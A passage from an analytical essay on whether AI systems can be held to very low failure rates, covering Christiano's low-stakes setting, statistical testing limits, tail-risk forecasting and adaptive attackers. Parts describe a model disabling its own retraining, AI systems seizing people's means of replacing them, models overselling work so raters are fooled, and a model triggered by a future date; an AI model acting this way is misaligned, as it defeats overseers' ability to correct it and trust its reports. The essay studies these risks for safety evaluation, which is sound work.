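where c sets the overall strictness and b sets how much rarer large harms must be. If b is 1, a harm ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Each tenfold band may then add the same amount of expected harm, so the curve puts no limit on the total unless harm itself has a limit. If b is 1.5, each band may add only about a third as much as the one before, and the total is finite. The choice of b therefore expresses how much worse society considers one large accident than many small ones with the same total harm.

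Nuclear engineers use curves of this kind. They work out possible accident sequences, estimate how often each would occur and how much radiation people nearby would receive, and compare the results with a target curve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts an industry method like this as one way for designers of new reactor types to choose which accidents their licence applications must analyse.

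The far end of the curve, where losses are largest, would be the difficult part for an AI system. Suppose the curve's exponent, b, is 1.5, a model's losses have an exponent of 1.1, and losses of $10,000 are ten times rarer than the curve requires. Because the model's losses become rarer more slowly than the curve requires as they grow, the model would exceed the limit at about $3.2 million. Tests that recorded only losses of around $10,000 would show a tenfold margin. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers can calculate the far end from component failure rates, but a learned model has no such rates.

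Banks and insurers often use measures of the worst cases. Value-at-risk at 99% is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss within that worst 1%. In the Pareto example, the value-at-risk of a single failure is about $66,000 and the expected shortfall about $724,000. Value-at-risk would be the same if every loss above $66,000 were a thousand times larger, so capping it does not limit the worst losses. Expected shortfall rises with those losses, but as Chen and Wang note, it can be infinite when the mean is. It is also hard to estimate, because in a record of 1,000 failures it depends on only the ten largest.

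Spreading risk can also make extreme losses more likely. A company might divide its work equally between two independent systems so that neither can cause the full loss. This makes a very large total loss about 7% less likely if the exponent is 1.1, but about 23% more likely if it is 0.7, because the company has doubled its chances of meeting an extreme loss, and many such losses are still extreme when halved. Chen and Wang report more generally that diversifying across independent Pareto losses with exponents of 1 or less raises the probability of exceeding any given loss.

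Capping the loss from each failure requires much less knowledge. The company in the Pareto example needs to know that the cap will hold, but it doesn't need to know the exponent. If it caps the loss at $100,000, the expected harm per failure drops from $11,000 to about $4,700, although the cap affects fewer than 1 failure in 150 and the failure rate doesn't change. Caps work well for payments and for files with backups, but they are much harder to devise for an agent that could publish a dangerous secret.

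### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described a setting in which good average performance would be enough. He called a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions makes much difference on its own. In such a situation, what matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The assumption separates one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on, from the problem of preventing catastrophes. Christiano did not claim that it holds in the real world.

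The formal version considers a sequence of T decisions. The value of each possible decision is the expected outcome if the system takes it and then behaves well ever after. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that any one decision can make, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a mistake. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of the order of

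ρ × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Suppose one decision can do at most $100 of damage and the system learns after 100 decisions. Leaving out constant factors, the formula allows an average shortfall of $10 per decision over the first million decisions and $1 per decision over the first 100 million. If one decision could do $100 billion of damage, the average shortfall allowed over the first 100 million decisions would be $1 billion per decision, and the guarantee would be worthless.

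Christiano argues in two steps that training can achieve this goal. First, the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from individual decisions, so a system that learns to make good individual decisions will also do well overall. Second, by a known theorem, a standard training method that adjusts the system a little after each example keeps this sum within a bound that grows as √T. The theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks do not have. Christiano acknowledged this and relied on informal arguments and experience to extend the result to neural networks.

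In this setting a change in the mix of situations is tolerable, because the system may perform badly for a while but adapts before the damage becomes serious. That would make it much easier to choose a reference distribution, since developers could train on the decisions that arise instead of anticipating them.

Christiano had argued in 2018 that an average-case guarantee is not enough outside this setting. A powerful system could do irreversible damage quickly, so developers must ensure that it never fails too badly, even in new situations or with a small probability. He separated benign failures, in which a system meets something unfamiliar and performs poorly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, but hoped that developers could rule out malign ones. This applies a zero-harm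 standard to malign failures and tolerates benign ones. Christiano admitted that the boundary is not always clear, since a system that guesses people's preferences slightly wrong may then work skilfully against them.

### Objections to the low-stakes assumption

The low-stakes assumption requires that correction keep working. One critic pointed out that a model might fail by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. Retraining after 100 decisions doesn't help if the model disables the retraining at decision 50. Christiano's definition excludes this case, because such a decision would have an enormous ρ, but a developer can't make a situation low-stakes by assuming it is.

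Stakes can also rise as people hand over more work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their affairs. If that went badly, the employees might seize people's means of replacing them, rather than just embezzle a little, and eventually nobody could reverse the changes. Any one early act of delegation may be easy to undo even if all of them together are not.

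Dividing a large task into small decisions does not necessarily lower the stakes either, because failures can also cluster within a single project. A vote or a later check can correct a few independent errors, but if the same misconception affects thousands of decisions, they can add up to one large failure.

Christiano himself added that even in a world where every big change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could do great harm if people did not understand the steps. Retraining corrects only what somebody recognises as wrong. A model that gives slightly biased financial advice to millions of people may never do enough damage in one conversation for anyone to notice.

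One reader of Christiano's proposal later concluded that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, leaving sudden and irreversible failures as the main worry. That seems too optimistic. Redwood Research has described models that oversell their work on large, difficult tasks, and retraining misses this kind of error when the people who rate the work are fooled too.

### When a ceiling on the rate is enough

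Christiano's ρ × k, the most damage a system can do before anyone corrects it, is a practical test of whether a tolerated failure rate is an adequate target. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $500, and the company audits each batch of 2,000 before the agent may continue. Even if every refund in a batch is wrong, the company loses at most $1 million before the audit. If it can afford that, it can set a ceiling of 1 wrong refund in 1,000 and manage the agent by its average performance. It doesn't need to know how likely very large losses are, because the refund limit and the audit cap the loss.

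The audit must be able to detect the errors, and the limit must cover all the harm the agent can do. If the agent can also read customers' medical records, a $500 limit on refunds does not limit the damage from a leak. The company would need a separate safeguard, such as removing the agent's access to the records.

Now suppose the company lets the agent make payments of any size from its main account. A failure rate of one in a million would be a thousand times lower than the ceiling for refunds, but one mistake could empty the account before the next audit. Unless the company can cap or reverse the payments, it needs evidence about that particular failure, which a low overall rate does not provide.

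## Whether testing can show that a very low rate is met

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that fails with probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−n × p) when p is small. This probability drops to 5% when n × p reaches about 3, so a system with a failure rate above 3 ÷ n has less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

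The customer-service experiment by Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent 130 runs. An agent that broke no rule in any of them could still break one in up to 2.3% of runs. Lower ceilings need many more trials:

| Ceiling per use | Clean trials needed | Time in which a service with two billion uses a day has that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About a tenth of a second |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | About 2 minutes |
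| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 days |
| 1.4 × 10⁻¹² (one failure a year) | 2.2 trillion | 3 years |

To show that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with a single copy.

A system that only just meets the ceiling, with a true failure rate of one in a billion, has a 5% chance of getting through three billion trials without a failure. A system with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance, and one with a hundredth has a 97% chance. A system can fail once and still pass, but the tester then needs about 4.7 billion trials in total to support the same ceiling.

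### The case against testing for one in a billion

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that nobody could demonstrate such rates for complex software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

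Developers also repair the flaws they find, so Butler and Finelli asked whether one could extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Their fitted curve implied that each repair cut this probability about fourfold, so the developers would have to remove 23 flaws to reach the target. The last flaw would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

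Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead someone to believe. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer had no prior opinion about its failure rate. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a one in a million chance of running another billion. An observer may start with a higher opinion of the program, but to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that it has an even chance of lasting a million, the observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

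Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify such a strong prior belief. They considered the record of the team or method that produced the software. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. They also considered mathematical proof, but a proof applies to formal descriptions of the program and its surroundings, and either may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they found that it did not close a gap of several powers of ten.

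They also found diminishing returns from repairs. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common flaws tend to show up first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the flaws each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

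### Faster tests and other replies

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, each test covers a month of operation, and a tester could check the target failure rate in about 16 days. They expected few systems to benefit, because systems with infrequent inputs usually do more work on each one, and somebody must still determine whether every answer is correct.

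Computers have since made simulated testing much cheaper. Looking back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had raised the limits of what testers can show. They added that doubts about the test equipment, and about the means of telling right answers from wrong ones, then matter more. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, as others had claimed. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

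Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject failure probabilities for design mistakes as a waste of effort that invites self-delusion. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend current certification, saying that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rare enough, which is a question about probabilities. They would now put much more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claimed failure rate. They see good development practice as evidence that a program may have no flaws, the possibility in Rushby's formula, rather than as evidence of any particular failure rate above zero.

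Meanwhile, the requirements have become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail once in ten million demands, and designers of a later British reactor faced a limit of one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* discusses IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

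Testing time is less of an obstacle for language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If running and judging one response costs a tenth of a cent, three billion trials cost $3 million, which a leading AI company can afford. Three billion agent tasks at $1 each would cost $3 billion, which most companies could not afford. The developer also needs a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model.

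Updates are a further obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. A developer who replaces a model every six months must therefore start counting again with each version. If a version served two billion uses a day for those six months without failing, its record would support an upper limit of about six failures a year, but the developer would have withdrawn it by then.

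### What one answer per question misses

A test in which a model answers each question once discards useful information. If the model refuses, the chance that it would misbehave on any one attempt at that question, called the elicitation probability, could be zero or 1 in 1,000, and a single refusal can't show which.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this matters. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. First they took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they drew 10,000 answers to each request with normal randomness and used a judge model to check for harmful ones.

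| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% is the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, not the share of answers that are harmful. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting towards it. If each user asks once, the number of failures depends on the average elicitation probability, which can be tiny even when most requests eventually produce a harmful answer. But the results do show that a model with a 1.6% score has not reliably refused the other 98.4% of requests. They also reveal a difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which looked equally safe on one attempt.

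### Forecasting from the most dangerous test queries

In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using elicitation probabilities, the chances that individual queries produce a given behaviour, to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. Even if no query in a test of 1,000 makes the model misbehave, some are more likely to do so than others. The growth in risk from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 suggests how risky the worst in a million might be.

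The method begins by converting each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p, from about −2.9 at one in 100 million to 0.4 at one half. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the share of queries with very high scores falls off in a simple way:

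log P(ψ > s) ≈ a × s + b

Here a is a negative number. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1 ÷ n gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

This means that the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits misbehaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It should shrink by another quarter, to 4.5, for the worst query in 10,000, which gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000. If the pattern continues, a developer who had never seen the model misbehave would expect at least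 one query in a billion to elicit misbehaviour about 9% of the time.

Extrapolating this far turns small errors in the test data into large errors in the forecast. If the worst query in 100 had a probability of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁸, the forecast for a billion queries would be 30%. If the probability were 3 × 10⁻⁸, the forecast would be 3%.

In their main experiment, Anthropic's researchers had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making the substance. To avoid generating millions of answers, they calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

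When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by an average of at least three and a half powers of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the first method.

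The tolerated failure rate concerns a different quantity, which the researchers call aggregate risk. It is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities. This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts of aggregate risk were wrong by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

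Further tests came closer to real use. The researchers drew repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that gave the model a role, such as business or medical assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but a model's choices in such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

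Anthropic's researchers list several limits. The forecasts rest on ten scores, so they vary with the test set, which may also be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. They also lack uncertainty estimates. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and only adversaries who do not adapt to the model's answers. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to two billion is a two-millionfold increase. A developer can use a forecast over that range as a warning about a model, but not as a replacement for three billion clean trials, because it provides no confidence level for the ceiling.

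### Rare groups of dangerous queries

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) explains when these forecasts overestimate risk and when they underestimate it. Fitting a line to a few extreme scores tends to overestimate risk, which is consistent with the finding that underestimates were in the minority. The forecast can be too low when a group of especially risky queries is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use.

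Suppose 1 query in 10,000 belongs to such a group, and each has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the fitted line describes only the other queries, and the developer might forecast no failures. But a service with two billion uses a day would receive 200,000 such queries and have about 2,000 failures daily. The forecast would be wrong because the test set was too small, even though the mix of queries was the same in testing and use.

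The worst of n queries exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even an exact value of Q(n) is not an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined real chatbot conversations and found that the tails varied greatly between measures, such as toxicity and the chance of a harmful first word, and between test set sizes, so a single correction would not fix the forecasts.

Researchers have proposed training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users. The researchers mixed ordinary attempts to extract the password with a few much stronger attacks, chosen so that a small test would usually miss them. After the special training, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt was about 60 times smaller. Ordinary safety training reduced leaks by about as much, but it left the forecast less accurate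 than the special training did and changed the model's other behaviour far more.

The idea is risky because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Schwarzer and Niekum found that this often happened in early trials, so they blocked any training step that would raise the risk of a query. They also trained the models on the same mixture of ordinary and strong attacks used in the evaluation, although with different passwords, so the experiments do not show that the training helps with a kind of dangerous query that nobody has thought of.

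### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Anthropic's forecasts require elicitation probabilities as input, and measuring these by repeatedly sampling answers takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They sample answers from an unsafe version of the model, which misbehaves often, and then correct for the difference between the two versions.

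To make the unsafe version, they record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and calculate the average difference. Adding this difference to the activity while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. If x is an answer, p(x) the probability that the original model gives it, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does, the estimate from k answers is

(1 ÷ k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

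where h(x) is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. Each harmful answer counts for less the more the unsafe version exaggerates its probability.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it 20% of the time. In 1,000 samples, the unsafe version produces it about 200 times. Each of these counts as 0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005, so they add up to about 0.01, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the original model's rate of about 1 in 100,000. Someone sampling the original model 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of never seeing the answer.

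Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the saving was larger when the bad behaviour was rarer.

The unsafe version has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 times and a second kind 4 times in 100,000, but the unsafe version gives the second kind only once in a million. A tester with 1,000 samples from the unsafe version will almost certainly miss the second kind and estimate the total risk at 1 in 100,000 instead of 5 in 100,000. If the second kind turns up once, it counts as 40 harmful answers, because the original gives it 40 times as often, and the estimate jumps to 4%. These errors would average out over enough estimates,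 but a developer makes only a few. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by blending the unsafe version with the original, or by using it to write only the opening words of an answer.

They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which give little information about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, and no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm it. The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. So far, they have applied it only to single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering, although they describe how to extend it to reasoning models and conversations.

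Physicists and chemists have other techniques for simulating rare events. Dorman and colleagues adapted some of these in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), and used 8 million generated texts to study properties that they estimate occur in one text in a hundred trillion. Ordinary sampling would need far more texts. But according to Angell and colleagues, the experiments concerned the readability of texts from a small story-writing model. Nobody has a formula that a computer can use to score harm, as there is for readability.

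### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling still has to find examples of the failure. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes it. Suppose a model would act catastrophically only if 20 internal features were active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone who understood the network could calculate this probability, even though it is far too small to measure by sampling.

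The calculation depends on the features being independent as much as aviation's multiplication of failure probabilities depends on components failing independently. If the 20 features share a cause, they could all be active together on as many as 1% of inputs. The researchers hoped to find a description of the network whose parts are approximately independent. They admitted that their methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

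The evidence came from an experiment by Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random sequences of words or characters to very small language models, with one, two or four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model predicting one particular next word. They chose words that the models predicted between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and established the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs.

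The team's best method based on internals split the network's final internal state into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would lead to the chosen word. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the word. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that the team had moved on to theory and simpler networks.

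*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) complicates this ranking. It points out that importance sampling often found no example of the rarest words and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of accuracy could not handle zeros, so before applying it, they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not make this adjustment, because the true probability is what they are trying to find.

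Parulekar and Liu devised an error measure that accepts zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also tried a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of internal states pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on for nine thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but each stage only requires finding a one-in-ten event.

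When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better, because its estimates were usually too high. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but someone allocating a limited budget for investigations may not. The true rates were also uncertain, because at a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, which gives a standard error of 48%.

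Parulekar and Liu do not regard their estimates as certified limits, and they tested only the same tiny models on random sequences. They also describe later work by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026), whose method estimates some rare events in wide networks more efficiently than sampling does. But those networks have random weights, and nobody has yet shown that it works for a trained language model of useful size.

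### When deployment differs from the tests

All these methods estimate a failure rate for a particular mix of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The same operating system, for example, was much more reliable at some sites than at others.

The rule of three shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. Suppose one kind of request makes up a share s of the tests and a share s′ of real use. If all n tests were clean, about n × s of them were of this kind, so its failure rate could be as high as 3 ÷ (n × s). Its contribution to the failure rate in real use could then reach

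(s′ ÷ s) × 3 ÷ n

Three million tests without a failure support a ceiling of one in a million on the failure rate for the mix of requests tested. If 1 in 10,000 of those tests asked about drug interactions, there were 300 such tests, and up to 1% of these requests could fail. If a hospital then adopts the model and drug interactions become 5% of the model's work, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the ceiling. If no test asked about drug interactions, the results put no limit on how often the model fails on them.

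Importance sampling is less affected by a change in the mix of requests, because it estimates the risk of one exact request, and that estimate remains valid however often people make the request. A developer who knows the elicitation probabilities can also recalculate the overall rate for a new mix without retesting the model.

But people also phrase requests in new ways. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. The rewordings generally kept the meaning and were not attempts to trick the model, yet they often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the request asked instead for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. For Phi-4, the riskiest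 rewording of the same request raised the chance from about 1 in a million to 19%.

These are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording changes the risk less. But the worst version can determine the average. If people used the original and the 25 rewordings equally often, this phrase alone would bring Llama's average risk to at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore almost useless as an estimate for the same question across different wordings.

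Angell and colleagues respond by estimating the risk of many wordings and forecasting from the whole set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They tested this on the reworded requests by using 30% of them to predict the risk of the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they had divided the requests at random, so the test set and the set standing in for deployment came from the same source. The result supports testing many wordings, but it does not show what happens when users start asking about something else.

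Anthropic's forecasts have the same limitation. The researchers studied changes in the number of queries but not in their kind. They hope that, for many risks, past queries resemble future ones, so that a developer can draw test queries from earlier use or a small trial. This is reasonable for a service whose use changes little, such as one that answers questions about bills, but much less so for an agent that has just gained a new tool, because users will give it tasks that no earlier user could have given it.

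Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center care about tiny probabilities mainly because a different mix of inputs can make them large. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester may be unable to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but could generate millions of newspapers with random presidents and events, a few of which might convince the model. The tester would then need only to estimate how often the model is convinced, without having to find a newspaper that convinces it.

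This replaces guessing the right input with an easier problem, but somebody still has to choose a range of inputs broad enough to include it. An audience member asked why the probability on ordinary inputs should be informative about adversarial ones. Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training has the same difficulty, because people must come up with plausible situations to train on. The reply is fair, but it implies that a better estimator would not remove the need to anticipate how people will use the model.

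Real use supplies the right mix of queries. Anthropic's researchers suggest that developers keep tracking the highest elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as new queries arrive. A developer could then notice an approaching failure, provided that the dangerous queries become riskier gradually and don't arrive all at once as a new group.

The first users would still be relying on a model whose failure rate nobody had demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start with a less strict requirement if society has decided to accept the extra risk. The developer of an AI agent could limit that risk by restricting what the agent can do at first. For example, an agent that drafts payments for a person to approve can complete millions of tasks at little risk. That record would support a low ceiling on the failure rate for drafting payments in the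 same mix of tasks. It would be weaker evidence about an agent that sends the money itself, especially once customers give it different work.

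## Inputs chosen by an adversary

When a hospital adopts a chatbot, the mix of requests changes because the hospital's staff have different questions. An attacker changes the mix on purpose. An adaptive adversary tries an input, sees what happens and chooses the next input accordingly, which leads to a short argument against relying on a tolerated failure rate:

1. A failure rate is an average over a distribution of inputs.
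2. An adaptive adversary chooses the inputs.
3. If the adversary can find an input that causes a failure, at a cost worth paying, they will use it again and again.
4. A low failure rate in ordinary use therefore sets no limit on failures under attack.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices will pay any amount billed if the invoice contains a certain odd phrase, which appears on one honest invoice in a trillion. The agent would meet almost any ceiling on its failure rate in ordinary use, but a fraudster who discovered the phrase could put it on every invoice. The ordinary failure rate depends on the probability that an input elicits a failure, averaged across all inputs, while the fraudster needs only one input for which that probability is high.

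In real use, attacks arrive mixed in with ordinary requests. If a is the share of uses that are attacks, s the share of attacks that succeed, and p the failure rate in ordinary use, the overall failure rate is

(1 − a) × p + a × s

Suppose the ordinary failure rate p is one in a billion, one use in 100,000 is an attack, and a tenth of attacks succeed. Attacks then add 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate, which is a thousand times p. A service with two billion uses a day would have 2 ordinary failures and 2,000 successful attacks daily. Making the model a hundred times more reliable in ordinary use would reduce the total from 2,002 to just over 2,000. To reduce successful attacks to 2 a day, the developer would have to stop all but 1 attack in 10,000, or deter enough attacks that they fell to one use in 100 million.

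The 2,000 would probably also do more harm per failure than the 2, because attackers choose what goes wrong.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is true by definition, but a developer can respond by including attacks in the reference distribution, as the formula above does. Attacks by thousands of people follow measurable patterns, as shoplifting does, even though any one attacker may be unpredictable. A developer who has recorded about 20,000 attacks a day for a year can reasonably expect about 20,000 tomorrow.

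Such a forecast is fragile because a and s affect each other. If people attack more when attacks work, and a rises in proportion to s, then doubling the success rate quadruples the number of failures, and a defender who halves it cuts failures to a quarter. But the success rate can rise sharply overnight if somebody publishes an input that works and thousands of people copy it, and last year's average would not predict this. Aviation avoids the problem by leaving sabotage out of its probability analysis, and Anthropic's forecasts of rare failures assumed that attackers do not adapt.

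The third premise depends on what an attack costs and what it earns. Suppose a fraudster needs seven hours to find an input that makes an agent issue an undeserved $500 refund, and values those hours at $100 each. A single refund would mean a $200 loss, but 20 would bring a $9,300 profit. The fraud pays only if the input keeps working. A developer who notices the first bad refund and blocks the input the same day removes the incentive, even though the model had a flaw that someone could find.

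Quick repairs do not help against people who need to succeed only once, such as someone who wants instructions for a weapon. They also do not help with open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded.

There is some evidence that attackers often fail at the most dangerous tasks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of harmful answers said to come from Claude Fable 5. The company concluded that some came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. This offers some reassurance, since a popular model attracts many attempts. But a review can miss successful attacks, and the most capable attackers have the most reason to look like ordinary users.

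### Opponents who react to the estimate

Analysts of terrorism had a similar dispute. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took up probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents in nuclear reactors. In this method,

risk = P(attack) × P(success if attempted) × harm if successful

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. They wrote that basing probabilities on what analysts currently know is fundamentally no different for terrorism than for natural hazards or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can study the defender's plans.

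In the first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and carries out the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably would not work. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacker never carries out the two attacks they rank highest. In the second example, the attacker does not know what would work and copies the experts' first choice. Their top prediction then always comes true, even if they ranked the attacks at random.

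In both examples the attacker must know the defender's estimates, but keeping them secret does not solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine a defender with two targets, A and B. An attack on A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on either target would kill a million people if it were undefended. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both partially, which reduces the deaths at either to 200,000. An attacker who knew all this would choose B, so according to the formula the defender should protect B heavily.

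Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker switches to A. Protecting only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000. The same assumptions give these expected deaths:

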